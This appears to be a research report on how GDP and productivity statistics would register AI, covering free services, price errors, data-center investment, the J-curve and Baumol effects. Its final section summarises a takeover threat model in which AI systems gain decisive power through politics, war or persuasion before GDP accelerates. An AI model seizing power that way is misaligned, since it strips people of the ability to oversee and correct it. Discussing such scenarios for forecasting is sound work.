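GDP includes little of what users of free AI services receive. If an AI company rents $100 million of computing to answer their questions, GDP doesn't change, because the computing is an intermediate input and the company sells nothing. Advertising doesn't change this much, because advertisers buy ads to sell their own products, and GDP includes that expense only through the prices of those products.

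Free services that people use at work can still raise GDP. If a shop owner uses a free chatbot to write better advertisements and sells more goods as a result, measured output rises, even though the accounts show no purchase of AI. GDP mainly omits the benefits people get from using free services for themselves, such as to plan a trip, learn algebra or ask about a rash.

Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to value such use. Suppose 100 million people use a free AI service that costs $1 per user each month to run. The paid version sells for $20 a month, and in an experiment the average free user would accept $10 to give up the service for a month.

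| Method | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of providing the service | $1.2 billion |
| Users' own valuation | $12 billion |
| Price of the paid version | $24 billion |

The cost method fits best with existing practice, since BEA already values government services this way, but in both cases it misses gains in efficiency. The price of the paid version is probably too high a value for the free one, since most free users have decided not to pay it.

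Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, and four colleagues proposed GDP-B, an extended measure of GDP based on users' valuations of services. The B stands for benefits. To measure these valuations, researchers offer each person a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money. They vary the sum to estimate how many people would give the service up at each price. They make some of the offers real so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

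GDP-B then treats a new free service as if its price had fallen to zero from a price so high that nobody would have bought it. Most of the benefit therefore counts as growth when the service appears and spreads. In the example, $12 billion a year would add about 0.04 percent to a $30 trillion economy. After that, the service would add to growth only if it gained users or if people valued it more.

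The main objection to GDP-B is that it adds welfare to a measure of production. People would pay a great deal to keep running water, but GDP includes only the water bill. It leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay, for bread and antibiotics as well as for chatbots. Adding consumer surplus only for new digital services would make them look more important than older goods. A statistic that included it for everything might be useful, but it could not replace GDP for estimating tax revenue or comparing output with employment.

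If millions of people started to enjoy free AI companions, GDP-B could rise sharply even if the economy's capacity to produce everything else stayed the same, so a rise in GDP-B alone is not enough to identify a broad acceleration in production. Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of this problem by estimating AI production from the amount of computing used, including the computing used to answer free users. Their method measures how much AI is running, but not what its answers are worth.

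### The post-2004 slowdown and why AI might differ

US productivity growth slowed after about 2004, just as smartphones, search engines and social media were spreading, and economists debated whether bad price indexes were hiding a technological boom.

According to Korinek and McKelvey, a 2016 study by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf and a 2017 study by Chad Syverson both found that the measurement errors were real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Across countries, the size of the slowdown was also not systematically related to how large the errors should have been.

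A measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If true productivity growth falls from 3 to 2 percent and the statistics understate it by half a point in both periods, measured growth falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, which is the same one-point slowdown. Official price indexes for computer chips already rose too fast, or fell too slowly, before 2004, so finding an error after that year was little evidence that mismeasurement caused the later slowdown in productivity growth.

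The same reasoning applies to an AI acceleration. A constant error would make growth look too low every year but would not hide a change in growth. To hide a moderate acceleration completely, errors would have to take an additional percentage point off measured growth. When statisticians update the weights often, the growth they miss is approximately

Missing growth ≈ AI's share of final spending × ln(old price / new price)

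The table shows how much final buyers would have to spend on AI for a flat price index to understate GDP growth by one percentage point.

| True annual fall in AI prices | Spending needed |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.8 percent of GDP |
| 50 percent | 1.4 percent of GDP |
| 94 percent | 0.4 percent of GDP |

In a $30 trillion economy, 0.4 percent is about $120 billion. Korinek and McKelvey put revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025, but much of this comes from businesses that use AI as an intermediate input, and errors in the price of intermediate inputs cancel out in GDP. If AI prices really fall by 94 percent a year in terms of what users value, the error could grow large enough within a few years to hide a moderate acceleration. If the true figure is closer to 30 percent, final spending on AI would have to be several times larger for the error to hide it.

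Korinek and McKelvey accept the earlier findings but argue that AI may eventually be different. Better chips and free websites helped people work and filled their leisure time, so the benefits were limited by what people could do with them. AI could replace human labor in more and more tasks, which would remove that limit and allow much larger gains and much larger measurement errors. They also expect that buyers may start to compare the price of AI with the wages of the people it replaces instead of the price of last year's AI. AI prices might then fall more slowly.

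The measurement problem would be partly solved if AI companies charged close to a human wage for large amounts of work. Their revenue would become a substantial part of the economy, and BEA can record revenue without using AI benchmarks. The additional goods and services that AI helped produce would also enter GDP when people bought them, though only as accurately as their own price indexes allowed. Price errors could therefore hide much of an acceleration while AI is cheap and its direct sales are small, but they are less likely to do so if AI does a large share of the economy's paid work.

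## How heavy investment distorts growth and productivity figures

Building data centers can raise GDP and labor productivity before AI has helped anyone else produce more, because BEA records a server as an investment. But it treats most of the staff time that a company spends on retraining and reorganizing as an ordinary cost, so learning to use AI can lower measured productivity just as the technology starts to bring benefits.

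### How a data center enters GDP

While a company builds a data center, BEA records the building as investment in structures and the servers as investment in equipment. The land doesn't count, because nobody produced it. Once the center opens, the computing it sells adds directly to GDP if final users buy it or a developer uses it to train a model, but not if a carmaker uses it to run a production line.

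In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) compare the two stages using a single rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips. They estimate that installing one costs about $4.5 million, including land, building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two-thirds of that. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run.

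At those prices, a rack in constant use would pay for itself in less than nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of about a year. They conclude that sales of computing from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as building the centers did.

That conclusion assumes that final users buy most of the computing, although Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split. It also relies on advertised prices, while large customers often negotiate their own. If a rack produced $6.6 million of output a year and businesses used half of it as an intermediate input, the rack would directly add only $3.3 million a year to GDP.

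### What $100 of servers adds

When BEA calculates GDP from spending, it uses this formula:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The investment term includes the full price of a server wherever it was made, so BEA subtracts the part that other countries produced. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. American GDP rises by roughly the $500 difference.

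The table applies the formula to an American company that buys $100 of servers.

| Origin of the servers | Investment | Exports | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made entirely in the United States | +$100 | None | None | +$100 |
| $75 of foreign parts, $25 of American assembly | +$100 | None | $75 | +$25 |
| Made entirely abroad | +$100 | None | $100 | None |
| Made abroad, with $30 of American chip design in the price | +$100 | $30 | $100 | +$30 |

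The last row resembles the business of Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States and has Asian companies make most of them. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of the service exports that American companies earn from such designs. If BEA missed the $30, GDP would be $30 too low.

Buying a foreign server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, and the two cancel when GDP is calculated. The purchase therefore doesn't reduce GDP, though news reports often describe these imports as a drag on growth, as in Semafor's *AI-related imports prove to be drag on US growth* (2026).

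Computer imports and computer investment may not cancel in the same quarter, however. Suppose a $100 foreign server arrives in March and the buyer installs it in April. In the first quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $100. In the second, investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $100. GDP doesn't change in either quarter, but an economist who subtracted computer imports from computer investment and ignored inventories would find that computers lowered GDP by $100 in the first quarter and raised it by $100 in the second.

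This may have affected estimates for the first quarter of 2025, when investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 104 percent, while computer imports rose at 236 percent.

### Competing estimates for 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software, before subtracting imports. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, subtracted imports and concluded that AI investment had contributed "basically zero".

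Carpinelli and colleagues calculated the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth with and without subtracting technology imports. In the first quarter of 2025, the investment added more than a percentage point to annualized growth before the subtraction and about 0.3 point after it. The net contribution was 0.6 point in the second quarter and 0.2 point in the third. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters.

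The research firm MRB Partners estimated that AI investment added 0.9 percentage point to GDP growth in 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.4 to 0.5 point after, according to Signal Briefing. The analyst Joseph Politano attributed only about 0.2 point of the year's 2.2 percent growth to AI investment, according to Tom's Hardware.

The assumed import share could explain most of this gap. The 0.9 point shrinks to 0.45 if half of the spending goes abroad, and to about 0.2 if three-quarters does. Published descriptions of the share disagree. TechRadar says that imported parts make up roughly 75 percent of a data center's cost. Tom's Hardware says that computing components make up as much as three-quarters of the cost and that most of the money for them goes overseas. By that description, the total import share could be as low as 40 percent.

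Investment still made a substantial net contribution to growth in early 2026. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, combines software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment and adjusts for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that this investment contributed 0.73 point of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth. That is after subtracting 0.45 point for net imports of computers and parts, so the contribution before trade was about 1.2 points.

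James Knightley of the bank ING calculated that technology investment accounted for 50 percent of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter, or 44 percent using a narrower definition. Neither figure subtracts imports.

| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92 percent of growth in demand | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | More than 1 point | 0.3 point |
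| MRB Partners | 2025 | 0.9 point | 0.4 to 0.5 point |
| Politano | 2025 | – | 0.2 point |
| Hatzius | 2025 | – | About zero |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.7 point |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44 to 50 percent of growth | – |

Economists also disagree about which imports to subtract. If households buy $20 of foreign laptops while a data center buys $100 of servers with $75 of foreign parts, total computer imports are $95. Subtracting all $95 from the data center's investment leaves $5, but the correct figure is $25. Soto and colleagues give less weight to computer trade, which reduces this error but requires an assumption about how much of that trade is for AI.

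Estimates also depend on which investment categories they include. Investment in software is about three times as large as investment in computers, and much of that software has nothing to do with AI. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) uses an even broader group of categories. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) lists them as information processing equipment, software, research and data-center construction.

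Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a narrower measure of AI spending on computer equipment. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributes only the spending above that trend to AI. Soto and colleagues caution that this method becomes less reliable over time, because other changes also push spending away from the old trend.

Companies' reports of capital spending can't show exactly how much AI investment counts toward US GDP, because they include land, ordinary computing and data centers in other countries, and leave out some leased capacity. Adding up BEA's inflation-adjusted series is also inaccurate, because relative prices change. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) notes that import prices for computers had risen about 15 percent faster than software prices over a year, so quantities valued at 2017 prices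 no longer add up correctly.

Carpinelli and colleagues also estimated the contribution from the production side, by adding up the value added of technology industries. They got 0.5 point for the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 point for the second, slightly more than their net investment figures, because value added includes what existing data centers earn. About half of the total came from computer systems design, an industry that also includes much ordinary IT work.

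### Why the boost from investment fades

None of these estimates shows how much smaller GDP would have been without AI. If data-center builders hire electricians who would otherwise have wired houses, investment in data centers rises but total output may not.

Investment can also affect spending that the estimates leave out. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites a 2026 study by Bigot and Espic, who attributed about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so that would add about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth. Some of the wealth came from AI companies' share prices, but AI should not be credited with all of it.

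Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. If data-center spending rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP and half of it goes to imports, GDP growth is about half a percentage point higher that year. If spending then stays at 2 percent, it adds nothing to growth the next year, and if it falls back to 1 percent, it subtracts half a point.

An investment boom would therefore be unlikely to produce growth figures that look like a moderate economy-wide acceleration for long. If half the money went to imports, spending would have to rise by 2 percent of GDP each year, or about $620 billion in a $31 trillion economy, to add one percentage point to annual growth. According to Tom's Hardware, the five largest American technology companies were expected to spend a total of up to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

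A much smaller increase in spending is enough to add a percentage point to annualized growth in a single quarter. If spending measured at an annual rate rises by $155 billion from one quarter to the next, the domestic half of that increase raises GDP by 0.25 percent, which is one percentage point when annualized.

Servers also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that companies can benefit from cheaper and more powerful equipment only if they keep buying the latest generation. If $100 billion of servers lasts four years, a company must spend $25 billion a year just to maintain its capacity, and all of that counts as investment.

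### How labor productivity can rise without better AI

Construction adds to hours worked as well as to output, so it doesn't automatically raise labor productivity. The effect is larger once the servers are running, because a rack that earns $6.6 million a year needs very little labor and so adds much more to output than to hours.

This can happen even if AI research has not sped up and users gain nothing. BEA counts a training run as research investment even if the run fails, and it counts a household's subscription as consumption even if the household hardly uses the service.

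TFP helps separate the effect of more equipment from the effect of better technology. If capital's share of costs is 0.4, raising growth in capital per hour worked by 2.5 percentage points would add one percentage point to labor productivity growth and nothing to TFP growth.

Sytsma compared 2010–2019 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025. Capital's contribution to annual labor productivity growth rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, and the contribution of workers' skills rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 points. TFP growth rose only modestly. Most of the improvement therefore came from workers having more equipment and software, although Sytsma does not claim that AI caused it.

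TFP separates the two causes only if BLS measures capital correctly. If its price index for servers falls too slowly, BLS will count too little new computing capacity and attribute some of the servers' output to TFP. If companies install servers and leave them idle, recorded capital rises while output doesn't, and TFP falls even though the technology is as good as before. Measured TFP is also wrong when companies build assets that the accounts don't record.

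### The productivity J-curve

A company that adopts AI has to train its staff, redesign jobs and organise its data. In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson compares a team that redesigns an organisation with a team that puts up an office building. Both create something that will be useful for years, but the accounts record only the building as output.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled how this omission affects productivity figures. In the early years of a new technology, companies use workers and equipment to create intangible assets that statisticians don't count, so measured productivity is too low. Later, those assets raise measured output, but statisticians leave them out of capital input, so TFP growth looks too fast. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

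When the hidden investment is small compared with the economy, the reasoning leads to this approximation:

True TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ (I/Y) × (gᵢ − gₖ) − (R/Y) × (gᵣ − gₖ)

Y is measured output, I is hidden investment, and R is what the existing hidden assets add to output in a year. The terms gᵢ, gᵣ and gₖ are the growth rates of I, R and recorded capital. The error is zero if all three grow at the same rate, and it appears when hidden investment surges. Measured TFP growth is therefore roughly correct in a country whose companies always spend the same share of their resources on training.

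If recorded capital stays constant, the formula simplifies to the increase in I minus the increase in R, divided by Y. In the table's example, hours and recorded capital never change and true TFP grows by about 1 percent a year. Each dollar of hidden investment adds 20 cents a year to output, starting the following year.

| Year | Output without hidden assets | Added by hidden assets | Hidden investment | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
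|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 101 | 0 | 1 | 100.0 | 0.0 percent |
| 2 | 102 | 0.2 | 2 | 100.2 | 0.2 percent |
| 3 | 103 | 0.6 | 2 | 101.6 | 1.4 percent |
| 4 | 104 | 1.0 | 1 | 104.0 | 2.4 percent |
| 5 | 105 | 1.2 | 0 | 106.2 | 2.1 percent |
| 6 | 106 | 1.2 | 0 | 107.2 | 0.9 percent |

In year 2, hidden investment rises by 1 and output from hidden assets rises by 0.2, so the statistics understate TFP growth by about 0.8 point. In year 4, hidden investment falls by 1 while output from hidden assets rises by 0.4, so the statistics overstate TFP growth by about 1.4 points. An economist who saw only the last column would conclude that TFP growth had accelerated by more than two points between years 2 and 4, although it had not accelerated.

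The J-curve is a measurement error, separate from the time a technology takes to become useful. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* recounts that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity figures. Much of that delay was real, as it was with electric motors. A factory that had not yet rearranged its production lines was not producing more than the statistics recorded.

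### The estimate for computers and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to US data on computer hardware and software. Adjusting for the related intangible assets raised the level of TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, the official figures would have understated TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year.

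Researchers have used stock-market values to estimate the size of assets that company accounts don't record, such as trained staff and better ways of working. Suppose companies with an extra $1 million of computers tend to be worth an extra $3 million on the stock market. The computers explain $1 million of that, and the researchers attribute the other $2 million to the unrecorded assets.

Investors may have had other reasons to pay the extra $2 million. Companies that buy many computers may have better managers or less competition, or investors may be too optimistic. Excess optimism is a particular problem for AI, because the method could count a bubble in AI companies' shares as an enormous stock of useful training and reorganisation.

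Official statistics may also miss less than they did in the 1990s. Robert Fay, in *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Will Be Hard to Quantify*, recalls that American policymakers understood that decade's productivity gains only after statistical agencies revised their data. He thinks the risk of missing such gains is smaller now because statisticians have become much better at measuring intangibles. Sytsma adds that companies can rent AI through the cloud without building their own infrastructure, which could shorten the delay between adopting AI and benefiting from it.

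### How much hidden investment could conceal

A more basic objection is that almost any result fits the J-curve. Its proponents can attribute weak measured productivity growth to continuing investment, and strong growth to that investment paying off. Syverson himself writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was broadly adopted, this would not show that AI was having no effect.

However, the formula limits what the theory can explain. To conceal a moderate acceleration completely, hidden investment would have to rise by at least 1 percent of output every year. After three years it would reach 3 percent of output, or more than $900 billion a year in the United States. If everyone with a 40-hour week contributed equally, each would spend more than an extra hour a week on training and reorganisation, which is plausible. After ten years the extra time would be four hours a week,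 which surveys of employers and workers should easily detect.

Unmeasured investment could not hide explosive growth for even two years. To conceal 16.5 extra percentage points of growth, everyone would have to spend about six and a half hours a week on investment that the statistics miss in the first year, and around twice that in the second.

The J-curve would therefore be a less plausible explanation for weak growth if a survey showed that companies spend little extra time adapting to AI. It would also be less plausible if that time surged and then leveled off without any later rise in measured TFP. In the example, growth starts to recover in year 3, as soon as hidden investment stops increasing. If companies in an industry had finished most of their retraining and the industry's TFP growth stayed low for another five years, the most likely explanation would be that the investment had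 produced little.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests compare industries that use AI heavily with those that don't. If a hidden surge of investment were the main influence on the figures, measured productivity growth should initially slow in the industries that adopt AI fastest.

The data so far show no such slowdown. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* finds faster labor productivity growth in industries with higher AI adoption, although adoption explains only a small part of the overall improvement since 2022. That improvement is also narrow. When industries are ranked from the lowest contribution to the highest, those making up the first 64 percent of the economy's value added together made no net contribution to productivity growth. Syverson's comparison of sectors gave a similar result, though it could have been due to chance.

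Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity appeared to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly consistent. The exposed industries may therefore have been growing faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

These results are weak evidence against a large early dip, but they don't rule out a smaller one. An industry could gain two points of productivity growth from AI, lose one to hidden investment and still look better than average. Companies also use AI lightly even where many have adopted it, so most of the reorganisation may not have started. None of the industry comparisons measures the hidden investment itself. A stronger test would follow the same companies for several years and record their output and the hours they spent adapting to AI.

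## Why rapid progress in one sector may barely move total GDP

Even if BEA measured every price, research result and hidden investment correctly, an acceleration confined to AI research would add little to GDP, because AI research is a small part of the economy. If that research later made AI services almost free, people might spend a smaller share of their money on them. Growth would then depend mostly on the parts of the economy that AI had not improved.

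### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a formula for what one sector contributes to the productivity growth of a whole economy:

Contribution = (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × sector's productivity growth

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) uses oil as an example. Oil sales are normally about 2 percent of GDP, so if producers get 1 percent less oil from the same inputs, the economy loses about 0.02 percent of its output.

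The formula uses sales because a supplier's gains pass to its customers. Suppose a flour mill in an economy with a GDP of $1,000 spends $60 on wheat and power and sells $100 of flour. If the mill becomes 1 percent more productive, it makes an extra $1 of flour from the same inputs, and GDP rises by 0.1 percent. Weighting the gain by the mill's value added of $40 would give only 0.04 percent. Sales count intermediate inputs more than once, so the weights add up to more than 100 percent (about 180 percent in the United States in 2007).

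Hulten's theorem assumes perfect competition, in which no company can influence prices. Everyone who uses a good then values the last unit they buy at its price, so moving that unit from one user to another does not change total output. An economist who knows a sector's sales can therefore estimate how a small change in its productivity affects GDP without knowing its supply chains or how easily its customers could switch to something else.

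### What AI research would add if fully measured

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States used $109.6 billion of computing for AI training and research in 2025, about 0.37 percent of a $30 trillion GDP. They assume that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of computing about three times as effective each year.

A threefold gain is too large to put straight into a formula for small changes. Splitting the year into many small steps gives total productivity growth of ln 3, or 110 percent, and

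0.37 percent × 1.10 = 0.40 percentage point

The other ways of weighting the gain produce different results. These calculations hold spending constant to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of buying more computers.

| Weights | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Prices at the start of the year | 0.73 point |
| Prices at the end of the year | 0.24 point |
| Fisher average of the two | 0.49 point |
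| Updated continuously | 0.40 point |

BEA records almost none of this, because it values companies' own research at cost. But even 0.4 percentage point would be hard to notice, because it equals the average revision to a year's GDP growth and is less than half the fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025.

A steady threefold gain would also add the same amount to growth every year, so growth would not accelerate. If AI companies doubled their pace to a ninefold gain each year, the contribution would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. To raise growth by a full point at the 2025 level of spending, the yearly gain would have to jump from threefold to about 46-fold.

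This limit could weaken quickly. If spending on AI computing grew as fast in 2026 as in 2025, computing for research would reach about $265 billion, and a threefold gain would contribute roughly 0.9 percentage point. That estimate is generous because it assumes that tripling effective computing triples the value of the research.

### Where the theorem fails

The theorem is less accurate for large changes, because a sector's share of spending changes along with its productivity. A series of supply shocks raised oil sales from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. Baqaee calculates that using the original share would have understated the damage by a factor of about three. If AI made something far cheaper and its share of spending fell, using the original share would instead overstate the benefit.

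Market power causes a different error. If an AI company charges far more than its costs, customers value additional use at more than it costs to provide, so moving resources into AI can raise output even if nobody's technology improves.

New suppliers can also add more to GDP than the theorem predicts. Baqaee and his co-authors found that in Belgian manufacturing, adding 1 percent more suppliers reduced a customer's unit costs by about 0.3 percent. The effect would be zero under perfect competition. They attribute about half of Belgium's productivity growth from 2002 to 2018 to changes in suppliers. An AI start-up that offers something no existing supplier sells could therefore add more to GDP than its revenue suggests.

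### What free software would be worth

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) examines how much the economy would grow if all software became free. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and adding more helps only up to a point if the staff, buildings and equipment used with it stay the same.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a production formula that can put numbers on this:

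Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below one, every task is a "weak link", meaning that even an unlimited amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another.

If a task that accounts for a share s of spending becomes unlimited and everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows that multiple for three values of σ.

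| Share of spending that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 20 percent | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |

With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only 2 percent larger, or about 4 percent larger if the people who used to write it moved to other work. Making half of the economy's work unlimited would double GDP. A doubling over four years would meet the definition of explosive growth, but growth would then slow until AI took over more of the remaining work.

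Much depends on σ, and evidence for its value is limited. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's (2025) estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that estimate measures how easily companies substitute capital for labor, which is not quite the same as substituting one task for another.

### Why slow sectors come to dominate growth

A barber today can give about as many haircuts in an hour as a barber could a century ago. Barbers still earn much more than they did, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where productivity and pay had risen. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, and it gives slow-growing sectors more and more weight in the economy.

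Suppose productivity grows by 30 percent a year in a sector that starts with 20 percent of spending, and by 1 percent a year everywhere else. With σ at 0.5, economy-wide productivity growth changes as follows.

| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Economy-wide productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 10 | 6.6 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 20 | 2.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
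| 30 | 0.6 percent | 1.2 percent |

By year 30 the fast sector is about 2,600 times as productive as it was at the start and is still improving by 30 percent a year, but total GDP growth has fallen almost to the slow sector's rate.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) estimates that the rising weight of slow-growing sectors took 20 percentage points off total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 point a year.

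Automation can work against this by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, TFP growth from then to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. For AI, this implies that GDP growth would depend more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how much better it becomes at writing software. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for which tasks companies automated each year, an input Jones and Tonetti call "heroic."

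They also simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, but the result shows how much depends on the last few tasks, because growth in this simulation explodes only once machines have taken over all of them.

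So far, AI's share of the economy has been rising. Korinek and McKelvey treat AI as if it were a separate country that imported electricity and labor, and calculate that its value added rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, when it was about 0.8 percent of US GDP. Lower prices have led customers to spend more on AI in total, and AI companies have spent more on training. By contrast, semiconductors improved enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable. For now, AI contributes little to GDP growth mainly because it started small. Baumol's argument would start to apply once customers had most of the AI they wanted and spent the money they saved from lower prices on other things.

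### New goods after full automation

A common reply to Baumol is that AI and robots might eventually do everything, leaving no slow sector. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) defines growth as an average in which each good's growth is weighted by its share of spending. He argues that measured growth could still be slow even without a slow sector, because people would keep shifting their spending to new goods.

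In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. When people spend 10 percent of their money on quartets, the economy grows by 4.6 percent a year. When they spend 90 percent, it grows by 1.4 percent. Growth has fallen even though people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well.

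If the quartets later disappeared, people would have as much food as if nobody had invented them, but real GDP would be lower. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it produces today.

GDP has this flaw because people's tastes change as they get richer. If they always divided their spending in the same proportions at any given set of prices, the flaw would disappear. Errors in price indexes don't cause it, since in the example statisticians observe every price correctly and include the new good as soon as it appears.

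Full automation could still produce extremely fast growth. If each robot can build five others in a year and the economy devotes 20 percent of its robots to building more, their number doubles every year. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so biology doesn't suggest a low limit on how fast machines could reproduce. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds back GDP growth before it has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he thinks growth is as likely to peak below ten times today's rate as above it. Ten times 2.5 percent is 25 percent, which this report would count as explosive growth.

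His argument applies mainly to periods of 20 years or more. He accepts that GDP follows prosperity well over short periods, when the goods people buy hardly change. New goods are therefore unlikely to keep an acceleration that began in 2027 out of the 2028 figures, but they could make slow growth in 2050 very misleading.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used GDP to define how suddenly AI would transform the world. In a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes him, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and similarly doubles over eight years before it doubles within two. Annual growth would reach about 19 percent before it reached 100 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for one lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's version would still be fast by most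 people's standards.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something first. Before anyone built AI that transforms the world, someone would build a slightly less capable system that already had large economic effects. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement over takeoff speed was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. If he is right, GDP statistics would give several years' warning of the most extreme growth.

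The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually but remain a tiny part of the economy until just before it overtook everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied with arithmetic that assumes AI and people can do exactly the same work, so total output is the sum of what each produces. The table holds human output constant at 100.

| Growth of AI output | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling | Growth of total output in the four years before |
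|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 100 | 98 percent |
| Fourfold a year | 50 | 50 percent |
| Tenfold a year | 12.5 | 12.5 percent |

If AI output triples each year, even slight growth in human output is enough for the whole economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy grows at an almost ordinary rate for four years and then doubles within a year.

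AI growth is below this threshold by one measure and above it by another. In the 2025 figures from Korinek and McKelvey, it was about 2.4-fold measured by spending and almost 24-fold after adjusting for quality. Neither figure measures growth in how much human work AI could replace, which is what matters here. The arithmetic also ignores weak links, which would slow growth in total output.

### Kokotajlo's case that decisive capabilities could come first

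Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argued from four premises that GDP could look normal until it was too late to act on what it showed. He was concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

1. Faster GDP growth would be an effect of AI capabilities. It would begin only after companies had developed those capabilities and put them to use.
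2. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, with a delay of its own.
3. The capabilities needed for the two could differ. An AI system might become good at politics, war or persuasion before it could do most of the work in an economy.
4. The delay before a point of no return could be shorter. Raising GDP requires new products, factories and robots, while taking power might require only a few systems and much less time.

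He concludes that a point of no return could easily come before GDP accelerates, though he accepts that it could also come years afterward. Anyone who wants to use GDP as a warning would have to show that the two sets of capabilities, and the two delays, are closely related.

The delays might differ partly because new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI system that cost $1 million a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction but would be far too expensive to use in place of office workers.

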